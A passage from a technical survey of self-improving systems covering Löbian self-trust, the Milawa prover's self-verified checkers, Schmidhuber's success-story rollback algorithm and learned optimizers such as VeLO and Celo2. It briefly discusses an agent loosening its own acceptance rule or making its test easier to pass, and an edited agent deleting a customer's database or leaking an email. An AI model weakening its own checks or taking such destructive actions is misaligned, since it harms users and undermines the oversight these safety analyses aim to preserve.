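Their other reply is that the paradox does not depend on formal proof, and arises even if the agent with the button only trusts its later reasoning. In 2014 Fallenstein showed that almost the same paradox affects a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Limits on computing power do not remove the difficulty either, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to systems that only search for proofs up to a given length.

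These replies show that replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to make self-trust safe, but they do not show that every probabilistic agent faces the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that the properties of such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for several kinds of agents that maximize expected utility.

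*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives a reason to think probabilistic self-trust is possible. It describes a hypothetical estimator that takes heuristic arguments and returns a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. If told that a good argument for a large value of X exists, the estimator could raise its estimate of X without being given the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because the estimator never treats the conclusion as certain.

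### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the most fully developed probabilistic version. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer and receives newly proved theorems. Its probabilities work like prices for bets on the statements. By definition, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

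Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability the inductor gives φ on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's expectation today matches what it expects to expect on day f(n), with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. It will not settle into believing that a quantity is low while also predicting that it will soon think the quantity is high. They also prove a self-trust theorem, which says roughly:

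Pₙ( φ, given that P_f(n)(φ) > p ) is at least about p

For example, the inductor's current probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ more than 90%, is at least about 90%. The corresponding property for a proof system is "if I ever prove φ, then φ is true", which Löb's theorem rules out.

The inequality above is only approximate because an exact version would be wrong. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor will give φ a probability below 50%". If the inductor were certain that the later probability would be 50% or more, it should give φ a probability of 0%, because φ would be false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the theorem therefore gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The theorem uses a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p, instead of a sharp cutoff at p.

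This is self-trust without paradox, but an agent needs more than this to replace its checker. The result holds in the limit and does not bound the error on a particular day. More importantly, day f(n) belongs to the same algorithm after more computation. If someone edits the algorithm, the theorem does not apply to the edited version unless they can show that it also meets the defining condition. The theorem is also about beliefs, so it does not determine which actions or edits the agent should choose.

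### When deferring to a later opinion is unreasonable

Philosophers have discussed a similar principle for people since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle. In the form given by Spohn (2023), your probabilities today, on the supposition that tomorrow's will have certain values, should have those same values:

P_today( A, given that P_tomorrow(A) = x ) = x

So today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow. If you are equally likely to give A 80% or 40% tomorrow, you should give it 60% today.

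Following the principle is a mistake in some cases. Someone planning a night of heavy drinking may predict that at midnight they will be 95% sure they can drive home safely, but this is no reason to be 95% sure now. Similarly, someone who had soup for dinner should remain certain of it tonight, even though they know that in a year they will have forgotten and will think it unlikely, because most of their dinners are not soup.

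Spohn notes that the reflection principle is well known to hold only under restrictions. It is reasonable to defer to your later self if you change only through learning and sound reasoning. A logical inductor changes only by computing for longer and receiving more theorems. An edit to a checker could resemble learning, or it could impair the checker's judgment, as drinking does. An agent that loosens its acceptance rule will later be confident that its accepted edits are improvements. The reflection principle cannot justify the loosening, because it applies only if the edited checker's opinions already deserve trust.

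### Milawa: checkers verified by their predecessors

This work on self-trust was mostly theoretical, but a working program, the theorem prover Milawa, had already replaced its own proof checker ten times. Jared Davis built Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and presented it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009).

The original checker in the Milawa kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects theorems, is about 800 lines of Lisp. It accepts a proof only if every step follows one of the logic's primitive rules. Such proofs are simple to check but extremely long.

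The kernel has a command called "switch" that installs a new checker. Before anyone can use it, the current checker must have accepted a proof of what Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the fidelity claim:

if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts

Davis used this command to install checkers at levels 2 through 11. Each level verified the proof for the next, starting with the original checker at level 1. Each new level also accepts the steps of earlier levels. Anything it accepts also has a proof at the level below, though perhaps a far longer one.

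One of the new rules at level 2 turns "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. Level 1 requires a short derivation that starts with "not A or A", which the logic always allows, and combines it with "A or B" by a rule called cut to get "B or A". To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that builds the level 1 derivation for any A and B, and proved that its output is a well-formed proof, has the right conclusion and uses only valid steps. Level 2 has 26 such shortcuts, and the proof of level 2's fidelity claim involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes.

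Later levels add more powerful steps, and level 11 can apply whole sequences of proof-finding procedures as a single step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect by constructing a proof of the same theorem at each level:

| Level | Main addition | Proof size (millions of Lisp pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Construction failed | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
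| 4 | Groundwork for handling clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining procedures | 27 | 163 |

The level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between levels 2 and 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller and the checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. Not every level helped with this theorem. For instance, checking took slightly longer at level 5 than at level 4.

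These were second-order changes whose benefits compounded, because the shorter proofs at one level made it practical to verify the next. Davis chose the rules for each level and planned the proofs in another theorem prover, ACL2, so Milawa had a human proposer and an automatic checker.

### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

Milawa's fidelity claim is weaker than the premise the proof-based agent needed. The agent had to prove that if its successor proves φ, then φ is true. Milawa only has to prove that the original checker could have accepted any φ that the new checker accepts. When the successor is an exact copy, Milawa's claim is trivial, but Löb's theorem makes the agent's premise unprovable in general.

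On the Milawa project page, Davis explains that all the checkers accept only the same formulas as the first one. So if the first checker is sound, the later ones are too. The later checkers prove no new theorems, but they are faster, which matters a great deal in practice because some proofs are too large to construct at level 1.

Milawa never proves that the original checker is sound, so its designers have to establish that outside the system. Davis and Myreen did so in HOL4, a theorem prover with a stronger logic than Milawa's, much as an agent using S₇ can vouch for a successor using S₆. John Harrison's earlier verification of the prover HOL Light also relied on a stronger logic. He added an axiom to HOL Light's logic to prove results about the ordinary version. Kumar and colleagues later produced a semantics, a soundness proof and a verified implementation for HOL with definitions, which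 *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) cites.

### What users of Milawa still have to trust

A theorem prover can be wrong because its logic is unsound, because its code does not follow the logic, or because the system running the code makes mistakes. Davis and Myreen address all three for the theorem prover Milawa. They proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows the logic. They also built Jitawa, a system for running Lisp programs, and verified it down to its machine code, which greatly reduces the need to trust a compiler that might insert the same fault into every program it builds. Their final theorem is that Milawa, when run on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas.

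A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen also ran Milawa through its entire sequence of checkers. The run took five days and finished without an error.

The small C program that sets up the memory is unverified. The proof assumes that the routines for reading input and writing output work correctly and that the processor behaves like its mathematical model, and we also have to trust HOL4. These are much smaller assumptions than trusting every new checker separately, but they are not negligible. The verification uncovered two minor bugs in the original kernel, which Davis had deliberately kept simple and many careful people had read. Neither bug seems to have allowed a false theorem.

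### Which replacements a proof can justify

Milawa's method works when every approval by the new checker has a justification that the old checker would accept. Proving this shows that the new checker is safe relative to the old one, but not that it is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe to install. Measurements like those in the table provide the evidence that the later levels are useful.

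A similar method could work for some edits to a coding agent's checker. Suppose the checker runs a test suite, and an edit makes it skip tests whose results follow from those of other tests. If the agent can prove that they do, it knows the new checker will accept only candidates the old one would have accepted. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that systems should require proofs for all their self-modifications, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such proofs can protect any property the designers can state precisely and the system can prove.

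The method fails for a checker that accepts more than the old one. If a new version of Milawa had an extra axiom that the old version could not prove, the fidelity claim would be false. Sometimes one can still prove that a new axiom adds no contradiction unless there was one already, as Gödel did for the axiom of choice in set theory. But an axiom can be consistent with a system and still be false. For example, if S is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "S is inconsistent" creates no contradiction.

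Many valuable second-order changes lead the new checker to accept candidates that the old one would have rejected. For example, an agent may correct a test that wrongly rejects good edits, or replace the test suite with a learned evaluator that recognizes improvements the tests miss. The old checker cannot approve these changes by showing that it would have accepted the same candidates, so the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as how the newly accepted edits turn out.

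## Keeping edits that pay off in hindsight: the success-story algorithm

An agent can also judge an edit by making it and measuring what happens next. The success-story algorithm keeps an edit only while the agent has earned reward faster since the edit than before it, and otherwise restores the old version. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) described the first version, and *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gave it the form explained here. The algorithm needs only a record of the rewards that follow an edit, unlike Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, which requires a proof before each edit.

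### One life and a stack of edits

The agent has a single life, and its clock does not reset between tasks. R(t) is the total reward it has received up to time t. The clock also runs while the agent computes and tests edits, so an edit that takes longer to find must lead to more reward to be kept.

The part the agent can change is its policy, which determines how likely it is to take each action. Before changing any component of the policy, the agent saves the old value on a stack, a list whose newest entry is on top. The stack also holds stamps, each recording a time and the total reward at that time. At a checkpoint, the algorithm does the following:

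1. Find the newest stamp, t′, and the one below it, t″. If there is only one stamp, t″ is 0, the start of life. If there are none, go straight to step 3.
2. Compare the average reward per step since t′ with the average since t″. If the average since t′ is not higher, restore every value changed since t′, delete that stamp and return to step 1.
3. Add a stamp for the present time and let the agent continue. Its next edits go above this stamp.

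When a checkpoint ends, the surviving stamps t₁, t₂, …, t_V, from oldest to newest, satisfy the success-story criterion:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V)

Each fraction is an average from one stamp up to now. The average since t″ includes both the period from t″ to t′ and the period since t′, so step 2 amounts to checking whether the agent has earned more per step since t′ than it did between t″ and t′.

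### An example with three edits

Suppose an agent makes edits A, B and C at steps 100, 200 and 300, with a checkpoint just before each one.

| Steps | Edit at the start | Reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | None | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100–200 | A | 150 | 1.5 |
| 200–300 | B | 240 | 2.4 |
| 300–400 | C | 90 | 0.9 |

Another checkpoint occurs at step 400. The agent has averaged 0.9 since C and 330/200 = 1.65 since B, so the algorithm undoes C. It then compares B's 1.65 with the average since A, which is 480/300 = 1.6, and keeps B. A also stays, because 1.6 is more than the lifetime average of 580/400 = 1.45.

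The algorithm credits A with all 480 units of reward since step 100, although only 150 of them came before B. This is reasonable if A helped the agent find B, but A gets the same credit if the agent would have found B anyway.

Poor results after a later edit can likewise count against an earlier one. If the last stretch had brought only 50 units, the average since B would be 1.45, below the average of about 1.47 since A. The algorithm would therefore undo B as well as C, even though the agent earned the most while B was its newest edit.

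### Why second-order edits need no separate test

An edit that makes later edits better raises later reward, and the algorithm counts that reward in the edit's favor. It doesn't have to distinguish edits to the task part from edits to the improver. In the self-modifying version, the instructions that change the policy are ordinary actions with their own probabilities, so the agent can change how it makes future changes.

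The agent also influences when checkpoints happen. The algorithm does not evaluate a sequence of edits until a specific instruction ends it. Schmidhuber allows this freedom because rewards may arrive long after the edits that led to them, and because two edits may help together although each would hurt alone. Postponing a checkpoint has a drawback, because the waiting time counts in the average.

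The agent cannot change the rollback rule, so an edit can delay its own test but cannot make the test easier to pass. This prevents a checker from approving its own replacement, but it also leaves one part of the improver fixed.

*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) goes further and states that the agent learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The experiments only slightly support this. In one 1994 run, 8 of 167 surviving stack entries had changed the probability of the instruction that ends an edit sequence, and 5 had changed the probability of an instruction that makes edits. Nobody tested whether these second-order edits had helped.

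### Experiments

The clearest test of rollback in the 1997 paper uses a maze with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The agent can sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear. It uses Levin search to find a program that reaches each goal. Like the Gödel machine's proof searcher, Levin search gives more running time to more probable programs. After each success, a fixed rule raises the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program. The test lasts 40 rounds, starting with four goals and adding one after every ten rounds.

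Schmidhuber and colleagues ran this learner with and without rollback. They also compared resetting the probabilities with carrying them over whenever a goal was added.

| Probabilities when a goal is added | Rollback | Total steps | Edits in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | No | 1,670,000 | 377 |
| Reset | Yes | 1,050,000 | 61 |
| Carried over | No | 1,820,000 | 996 |
| Carried over | Yes | 873,000 | 63 |

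Compared with starting afresh, carrying over what it had learned helped the agent when it used rollback and hurt it when it didn't. Rollback helped, for example, on the sixth goal. After solving the fifth, the agent strongly favored the shortest program that reached it, which made the program for the sixth harder to find. As the search went on without reward, its average reward fell, and the algorithm undid some of the changes that were making the search harder.

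Each figure is for the best of 95 learning rates, and the paper doesn't give the spread between runs. Rollback also made the choice of rate less important. The agent with rollback solved every task at every rate, while the learner without it failed on many goals at high rates when it carried its probabilities over.

A fixed rule wrote all the edits in this experiment, but in another the agent wrote its own. Its instructions could add, subtract, multiply and copy numbers, and change the probabilities of instructions. It had to compute a series of functions from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸, and moved on to harder ones as its reward improved. It learned the last function almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would need about 10¹⁷ by the paper's estimate. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, about 200 were still in force at the end. The agent made edits more often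 early in its life than later, when there was little left to learn.

Random search is a weak comparison because it doesn't get the easier functions first and couldn't learn from them if it did. The 1994 experiments have a similar weakness. In one, an agent had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables. It averaged about 23.7 correct at the end, compared with 1.41 for an agent whose self-modification instructions did nothing. In a small maze, the corresponding figures were 79.7 and 12,637 steps to the goal. The control agents could not learn, so the results show that the whole system learns but not how much rollback contributes.

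*Simple principles of metalearning* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1996) describes a harder task, in which two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. According to the 1997 paper's summary, the average trial became 60 times shorter over 130,000 trials, and several variants of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, could not solve the task.

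Later methods have performed better. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) compared a self-modifying learner that used the success-story algorithm with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network with memory that learns the value of each action. On easy mazes, the self-modifying learner ended at about 30% of the best possible reward rate and the network at about 70%. On hard mazes, the learner ended at about 2% and the network at about 40%. A self-modifying learner that could choose when to use such a network did about as well as the network alone on the hard mazes, and got stuck less often. The plain learner may have done poorly because it processes what it senses in a primitive way, so its results do not show that rollback is at fault.

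cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes* does isolate rollback, though on a tiny problem. It is a reimplementation that teams of AI agents wrote in May 2026, according to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026). The learner had to reach the four corners of a 5×5 maze, one after another. Over ten runs, it solved 83% of late attempts with rollback and 70% without. A learner that started from scratch for each corner solved all of them. Rollback limited the damage from earlier learning, but on this problem the agent was better off forgetting everything.

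### Where hindsight misleads

The algorithm compares an agent with its own past, but a better comparison would be with the same agent without the edit. For example, suppose an agent's score rises by 1 point a round for ten rounds, from 51 to 60, for an average of 55.5. The agent then makes an edit that halves its rate of improvement. Over the next ten rounds its score rises from 60.5 to 65, for an average of 62.75. The algorithm keeps the edit, although the agent would have reached 70 without it. Harmful edits to the improvement process can easily pass this way as long as the agent is still improving.

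Bad luck before an edit can lead the algorithm to keep a harmful edit permanently. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of earning 1 unit at each step, but earns only 45 units in its first 100 steps. It then makes an edit that lowers the chance to 48%. If the edit survives its first few checkpoints, it will probably stay for good, because the average since the edit settles near 0.48 while the average before it remains 0.45. Testing the edit for longer doesn't correct the unlucky record from before it.

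Schmidhuber acknowledges that an apparently useful edit may be a fluke. He argues that better edits will usually outweigh the harm, and that the agent can always reverse a bad edit by making another. But when later edits succeed, the algorithm also credits the bad edit, which hides the harm. It also can't remove an early edit without removing everything above it on the stack. The newest edits are especially doubtful. In the 2019 maze experiments, the number of surviving edits jumped at the end of the agents' lives because the algorithm had tested the latest ones only a few times.

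Changes in the environment cause similar errors. If the users of a coding agent start sending easier requests, its reward rises and almost any recent edit looks good. If the requests get harder, the algorithm starts undoing edits, newest first, whether or not they helped. Schmidhuber replies that the agent cannot determine whether a drop in reward comes from outside or is a delayed effect of its own actions. This is true of an agent with a single life, and it is a good reason to run a second, unedited agent under the same conditions when possible. In cybertronai's mazes, every change of task emptied the stack until the designers required at least 200 steps of experience before testing an edit.

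Checkpoint timing matters even in a stable environment. Suppose an agent that has long scored 60 makes an edit that lowers its score to 57, then gains 2 points a round. Its average since the edit doesn't pass 60 until the fifth round, so any earlier checkpoint would undo the edit. The same short-horizon bias can affect learned optimizers. An agent that controls its own checkpoints could learn to wait longer, but bad edits would then also stay in place longer.

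Finally, rollback restores the agent's earlier policy but doesn't undo its effects on the world. If an edited agent deletes a customer's database or sends a confidential email, restoring the old code doesn't bring back the data or recall the message. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and suggests that agents may learn ways to repair some of the damage. Rollback is therefore best suited as an acceptance rule for agents whose mistakes do little harm, or for tests in an environment that people can reset.

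### Fitness-monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, keep a population of networks instead of a single history of edits. They start with a randomly initialized neural network that can change all its own weights as it runs. At each turn, the method picks a stored network, runs it for 1,000 steps and stores the changed version as a new member of the population. Networks with a higher average reward get more turns, which is why they call the method fitness-monotonic execution. The method doesn't need to roll back edits because older versions remain available, although it eventually drops the least recently used ones.

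Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that the success-story algorithm follows only one sequence of edits, which may make it slower to explore and harder to run in parallel. However, their own method loses some of the credit that algorithm gives early edits. A network gets turns based on its own reward, so one that performs poorly but could produce excellent successors gets few chances to do so. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead score a version by its descendants, which assumes that tests can be repeated.

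The experiments are small. In the first, a network chose between an option that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. It learned to choose the better option after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, no faster than hill climbing, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the best result. When the two options swapped places at random times, only the networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch.

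On Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing over five runs and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favored better ways of self-modifying. But the networks' changes also differ in kind from the random noise that hill climbing adds, and they may have been more effective from the start. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the changes that early and late networks make.

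## Learned optimizers: how a trained update rule behaves on new problems

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a learning procedure instead of designing it by hand. The clearest example is the learned optimizer, a trained rule for changing a neural network's weights. Researchers can run such a rule repeatedly from the same starting point, so they can compare early and late versions of an improver under the same conditions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments did not make this comparison.

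### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its errors. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The simplest update rule, stochastic gradient descent, moves the weights a short way against the gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α ∇ℓₜ(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t, ℓₜ is the loss on the batch of examples used at that step, and α is the learning rate. Adam, a widely used hand-designed rule, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a function U, usually a small neural network with parameters θ of its own:

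wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − U(∇ℓₜ(wₜ), …; θ)

The dots stand for further inputs, such as running averages.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, describe the training of U as two loops. In the inner loop, the rule trains a model for N steps while θ stays fixed. In the outer loop, another optimizer adjusts θ so that models trained this way have a lower loss. A common objective is:

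minimize over θ: E_τ[ (ℓ₁(w₁) + ℓ₂(w₂) + … + ℓ_N(w_N)) / N ]

E_τ is the average over tasks τ, each of which specifies a network, a dataset and a way of choosing the initial weights. Some researchers use only the final loss, ℓ_N(w_N). If the task score is minus the final loss, the outer loop maximizes the improver value V(I; T₀, n), averaged over many starting points. The optimizer applies every update it computes, so it is a proposer without a checker.

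The gradient of this objective is hard to compute through thousands of inner steps, so many researchers estimate it with evolution strategies. They add a small random change to θ in one run, subtract the same change in another, and move θ toward the version that trained its model better.

The outer loss determines what kind of optimizer training produces. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer selected for low training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found that targeting the final loss gave better final results than targeting the average loss, though it also made the loss sometimes stall or rise partway through training.

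### Why this is the best-measured case

Each inner run is a nested trial: a full run of an improver from a fixed start and budget, scored by what the improver produces. Research on optimizers routinely compares two improvers from the same starts with the same budget, but studies of self-improving agents rarely do. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues released the learning curves of more than a million trained models and repeated every configuration with five random seeds.

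They could do this because the inner runs are short and a computer scores them. The 2020 study used about 6,000 tasks, each taking less than a tenth of a second per step. It also split each dataset into four parts. The first supplied gradients to the model, the second supplied validation losses that the optimizer could use as inputs, the third was used to adjust θ, and the fourth tested the finished optimizer. The third and fourth parts serve the same purposes for an improver as validation and held-out tasks do for a task part.

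### Short-horizon bias

Each adjustment of θ requires new inner runs, so it is tempting to keep them short. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that this favors rules that reduce the loss quickly and then stall. They derive the effect on a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point appears in a slightly different place at each step:

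ℓ(w) = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ (wᵢ − cᵢ)²

The curvature hᵢ says how steep the bowl is in direction i. The random number cᵢ has mean 0 and variance σᵢ², and imitates the effect of using a different batch of examples each time. The true minimum is at 0. A step of gradient descent gives:

wᵢ′ = (1 − αhᵢ) wᵢ + αhᵢcᵢ

Let Aᵢ be the expected value of wᵢ². Since cᵢ is independent of wᵢ,

Aᵢ′ = (1 − αhᵢ)² Aᵢ + α² hᵢ² σᵢ²

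The first term shrinks as the weights approach the minimum, and the second is noise added by the step. The part of the expected loss that the optimizer can remove is ½ Σ hᵢAᵢ. To find the rate that makes it smallest after one step, we set its derivative with respect to α to zero, which gives the greedy rate:

α = Σ hᵢ² Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³ (Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

With a single direction, the greedy rate is the best choice for every horizon, because a smaller A now always means a smaller A later. Several directions must share one α, and the powers of h give the steep ones most of the influence over it. The greedy rule therefore soon lowers α to suppress the noise in the steep directions, and then makes almost no progress in the shallow ones.

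For example, a steep direction might have h = 1, σ² = 1 and A = 1, and a shallow one h = 0.01, no noise and A = 100. Each contributes 0.5 to the removable loss. We can compare the greedy schedule with a patient one that keeps α at 1 for 500 steps and then uses 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

| Removable loss after | 0 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy schedule | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
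| Patient schedule | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Anyone who compares the greedy and patient schedules during the first 500 steps will choose the greedy one. But its learning rate falls to about 0.02 by step 100, and most of the loss in the shallow direction remains at the end. The patient schedule first removes nearly all of that loss, while the steep direction stays noisy, and then needs only a short time to reduce the noise.

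Wu and colleagues measured this bias on a quadratic with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, a schedule optimized for the final step reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 63.86 for the greedy schedule and 42.19 for the best fixed settings. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. The bias therefore requires both noise and unequal curvature, which are usually both present in neural network training.

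Wu and colleagues also tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The schedule tuned over 100 steps did better at first, but after 20,000 steps its training loss was more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned over all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was less drastic. Using a single batch for each look-ahead removed the noise but did not solve the problem, because the tuned rates became so large that training was unstable.

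These experiments tuned only a couple of numbers, but a learned optimizer can encode a similar schedule in θ. Persistent evolution strategies are a partial remedy. They update θ about every 50 steps within a longer run and keep track of the earlier random changes. This avoids the bias from cutting a run into pieces, but it cannot show how the optimizer behaves beyond the longest run.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that starting every inner run from random weights still uses too much computation on early steps. Their method saves the model at the point of lowest loss in a run and starts most later runs from there. It also has the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first. With both changes, a simple learned optimizer trained an image classifier to 75.2% accuracy instead of 32.1%. Not all of this gain is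 due to the longer horizon. In a separate test on a small language model, imitation alone improved results substantially, while restarting from saved models without imitation made the optimizer's training unstable.

### VeLO: strong results near home

An optimizer that works only on its training tasks is of little use, because those are already solved. Early learned optimizers often failed to work on new tasks. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) notes that an optimizer developed on networks with one activation function did not transfer to networks with another.

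Metz and colleagues tried to solve the problem through scale, training an optimizer called VeLO on a wide variety of tasks with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (TPUs are Google's AI chips). On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks.

These test tasks resembled the training tasks, and VeLO did worse on problems that were less similar. It performed worse than hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. Its training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, it was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse in absolute terms from 200,000 steps onward. Its training runs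 had also always started from random weights. When researchers used it to continue training a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested the learned optimizer VeLO on four larger problests against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. VeLO had the lowest final loss in only two of eight comparisons. It scored 0.19, and Adam 1.00, on a measure of how quickly an optimizer reaches a target training loss or accuracy, where 1 is best. VeLO did lead when the targets were for validation data and the budget was in hours. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly because it reduced the training loss less effectively and so overfitted less.

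Later evaluators also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to tell it how many steps the run will last, and on two of the problems, whether it reached the training target depended on that number. VeLO's designers had compared it only with Adam on the same benchmark, and most of their evidence came from tasks closer to its training. The two careful evaluations of the same frozen optimizer therefore reached different conclusions because they used different tasks and competing optimizers.

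### Newer optimizers that learn less and transfer further

*Celo* (2025) reduced the compute needed to train a learned optimizer to 24 GPU-hours, but the resulting optimizer did not work on large models. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this failure to its learned schedule of step sizes. Their optimizer lets the user set the step size and rescales every update to a standard size, so the network only has to learn how to distribute the update among the weights.

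Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train on classifying 8×8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models used in its training, and did better than VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam. It also worked in a run of 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any in its training. In Atari games, where VeLO stagnated, it did about as well as AdamW.

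Celo2 combines a learned update rule with hand-designed parts: a step from Muon, a recent optimizer, and AdamW for some of the weights. A version without these parts was also stable on a smaller language model, though less effective. Restricting what the rule learned seems to have helped Celo2 transfer more than VeLO's enormous training helped VeLO.

Learned optimizers can still fall behind hand-designed ones on larger models. Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 with their longer-horizon method, and the result beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. They conclude that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest combining their method with the approach of µLO, a learned optimizer from 2024. µLO scales a network's initial weights and updates according to its width, so that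 a rule learned on narrow networks is more likely to work on wide ones.

Comparisons also depend on how much the competing optimizers are tuned. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer trained on tasks of only 160 steps that works on a model with 85 million parameters. On an image task, it beat Adam but lost to a tuned AdamW. However, searching for AdamW's settings took 8.6 times as much computation as training the learned optimizer, which can be reused on later tasks.

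The same approach works for rules other than optimizers. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its learning rule determines how it updates its behavior and predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a rule discovered by meta-learning from a population of agents in many environments. Some of the predictions the rule uses anticipate large rewards.

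According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a learned update rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. It also transferred to game environments it was not trained on, including NetHack. The transfer results are more informative about the rule than the Atari score is. A second version, Disco103, was trained on a more varied set of environments and did even better, so the variety of environments in the outer loop matters here as well.

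### Optimizers that train optimizers

All of these systems need an optimizer to adjust θ in the outer loop, and it is usually hand-designed. In a 2020 study, Metz and colleagues instead used a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, a problem unlike any of its training tasks. It did about as well as a tuned Adam. Training beyond 10,000 outer steps, the length of the inner runs in its own training, made the new optimizers worse. The experiment showed that a learned optimizer could replace Adam in the outer loop, but not that each generation would be better than the last.

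In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without any hand-designed ones. They started ten optimizers with random parameters and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimizer that was training it. At first, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged. Over ten days they improved, training sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

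We would expect this speed-up if second-order changes were helping. But the evidence comes from the learning curves of a single population, scored on tasks from the distribution it trained on. A stronger test would have an early and a late optimizer each train the same untrained optimizer, then compare the results. The experimenters also fixed the architecture, the tasks and the selection rule, so the optimizers could change how updates were proposed but not how they were evaluated.

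This success did not carry over to VeLO. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a new optimizer with the same architecture, the run soon diverged. VeLO could train an optimizer with an older architecture, and it matched or beat Adam on several small problems, but they concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW in the outer loop.

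### Weight matrices that change themselves

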